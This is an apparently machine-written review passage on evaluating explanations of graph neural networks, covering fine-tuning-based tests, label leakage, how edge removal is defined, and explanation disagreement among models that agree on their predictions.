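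Fine-tuning can also make a correct explanation look uninformative. If the original network used q and GInX-Eval deletes q, the network can learn to use p during fine-tuning, so its accuracy doesn't fall. GInX-Eval therefore measures what the data contain more than what the original network used, which makes it better suited to checking a benchmark's answer key than to checking a surrogate.

Retraining can also leak the class label. If an explainer deletes a ring from graphs of one class and a house from the others, the retrained model may learn to predict the class from the shape of the gap. *F-Fidelity* makes this objection to ROAR, the image method that Amara and colleagues built on. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports the same leak for a text version of ROAR. Amara and colleagues don't recommend GInX-Eval for routine use, because each explainer requires its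 own series of fine-tuning runs.

### What it means to remove an edge

None of these measures specifies what happens to the remaining edges when others are removed. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of removal. One deletes the edge from the graph, and the network then recomputes its weights. The other silences only the message that the edge carries. Suppose a node averages three neighbours with a weight of 1/3 each. Deleting two of the edges raises the third neighbour's weight to 1, while silencing their messages leaves it at 1/3.

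Di Mauro and colleagues built one edge ranking for each kind of removal and scored each ranking under both kinds. For GIN, which adds messages without rescaling them, the two kinds of removal gave the same results on all nine datasets, as their theory predicts. For GCN and a graph attention network, the comparison between the rankings depended on the kind of removal in 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and architecture. In nine of these, each ranking scored higher under the kind of removal it was built with.

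DnX scales down node features and keeps the links, so a test that deletes edges measures something other than the effect of its mask. A fair test would start with feature masking and report edge deletion separately. Any single score can also be gamed. Di Mauro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Azzolin and others that constructs explanations which score well without explaining the model.

### Do models that agree share explanations?

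If a surrogate that matched the original model's predictions also reliably matched its explanations, the first test would almost be enough. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) notes that evaluations usually compare several explainers on the same model, which is partly why few studies of graph networks address whether the two kinds of agreement go together.

The closest evidence comes from the STORE paper, in which the top-ranked edges of the GCN and its surrogate overlapped by 76.8 percent on average on MUTAG. Of the edges that appeared in either explanation, an average of 72.6 percent appeared in both. If every molecule had the average overlap, the second figure could be at most 62.3 percent, so the overlap must vary widely. For example, both averages would fit if two thirds of the explanation pairs were identical and the rest shared only about 31 percent of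 their edges. The paper doesn't break the overlap down by whether the predictions agree, so it is unclear whether the poor matches are the molecules that the models classify differently.

*Rashomon in the Streets* trained 116 graph networks on the same driving scenes and kept the 32 that performed within 5 percent of the best. For each scene, it ranked 45 features by importance in each of these networks and measured the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings. W averaged 0.07 across the scenes, compared with about 0.03 for random rankings by 32 networks. A W of 0.07 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.04 between two networks' rankings.

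When the researchers counted only correct predictions, W rose to 0.14. The rise may partly reflect the number of networks compared, since random rankings by only seven would also average 0.14. The researchers found some reassurance in the top few features, where another measure, Fleiss' kappa, was between 0.6 and 0.9. But their version of kappa assumes that chance agreement is 50 percent, so networks that each picked one of the 45 features at random would score 0.91, and networks that each picked five would score 0.60.

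Some of the disagreement may come from the explainers. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) found that small, deliberately chosen changes to a graph can strongly alter the explanation without changing the network's prediction. The fifth test therefore needs a control, such as the original network retrained from another random start. Only differences larger than those between the original and retrained networks show that the explanations respond to a change in what the network bases its predictions on.

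The more controlled experiments used other kinds of model. *Rashomon in the Streets* cites a 2023 study by Müller, Toborek and others, who trained models to give identical outputs on a dataset and still found significant disagreement between their explanations. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* trained pools of 100 networks on tables and images, and compared explanations only where two networks predicted the same class. On the tables, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap between the networks' top features more than changing the order of the data or which units were randomly deactivated during training. The paper treats agreement in predictions and agreement in explanations as separate properties, and warns that low overlap isn't conclusive evidence of different internal mechanisms.
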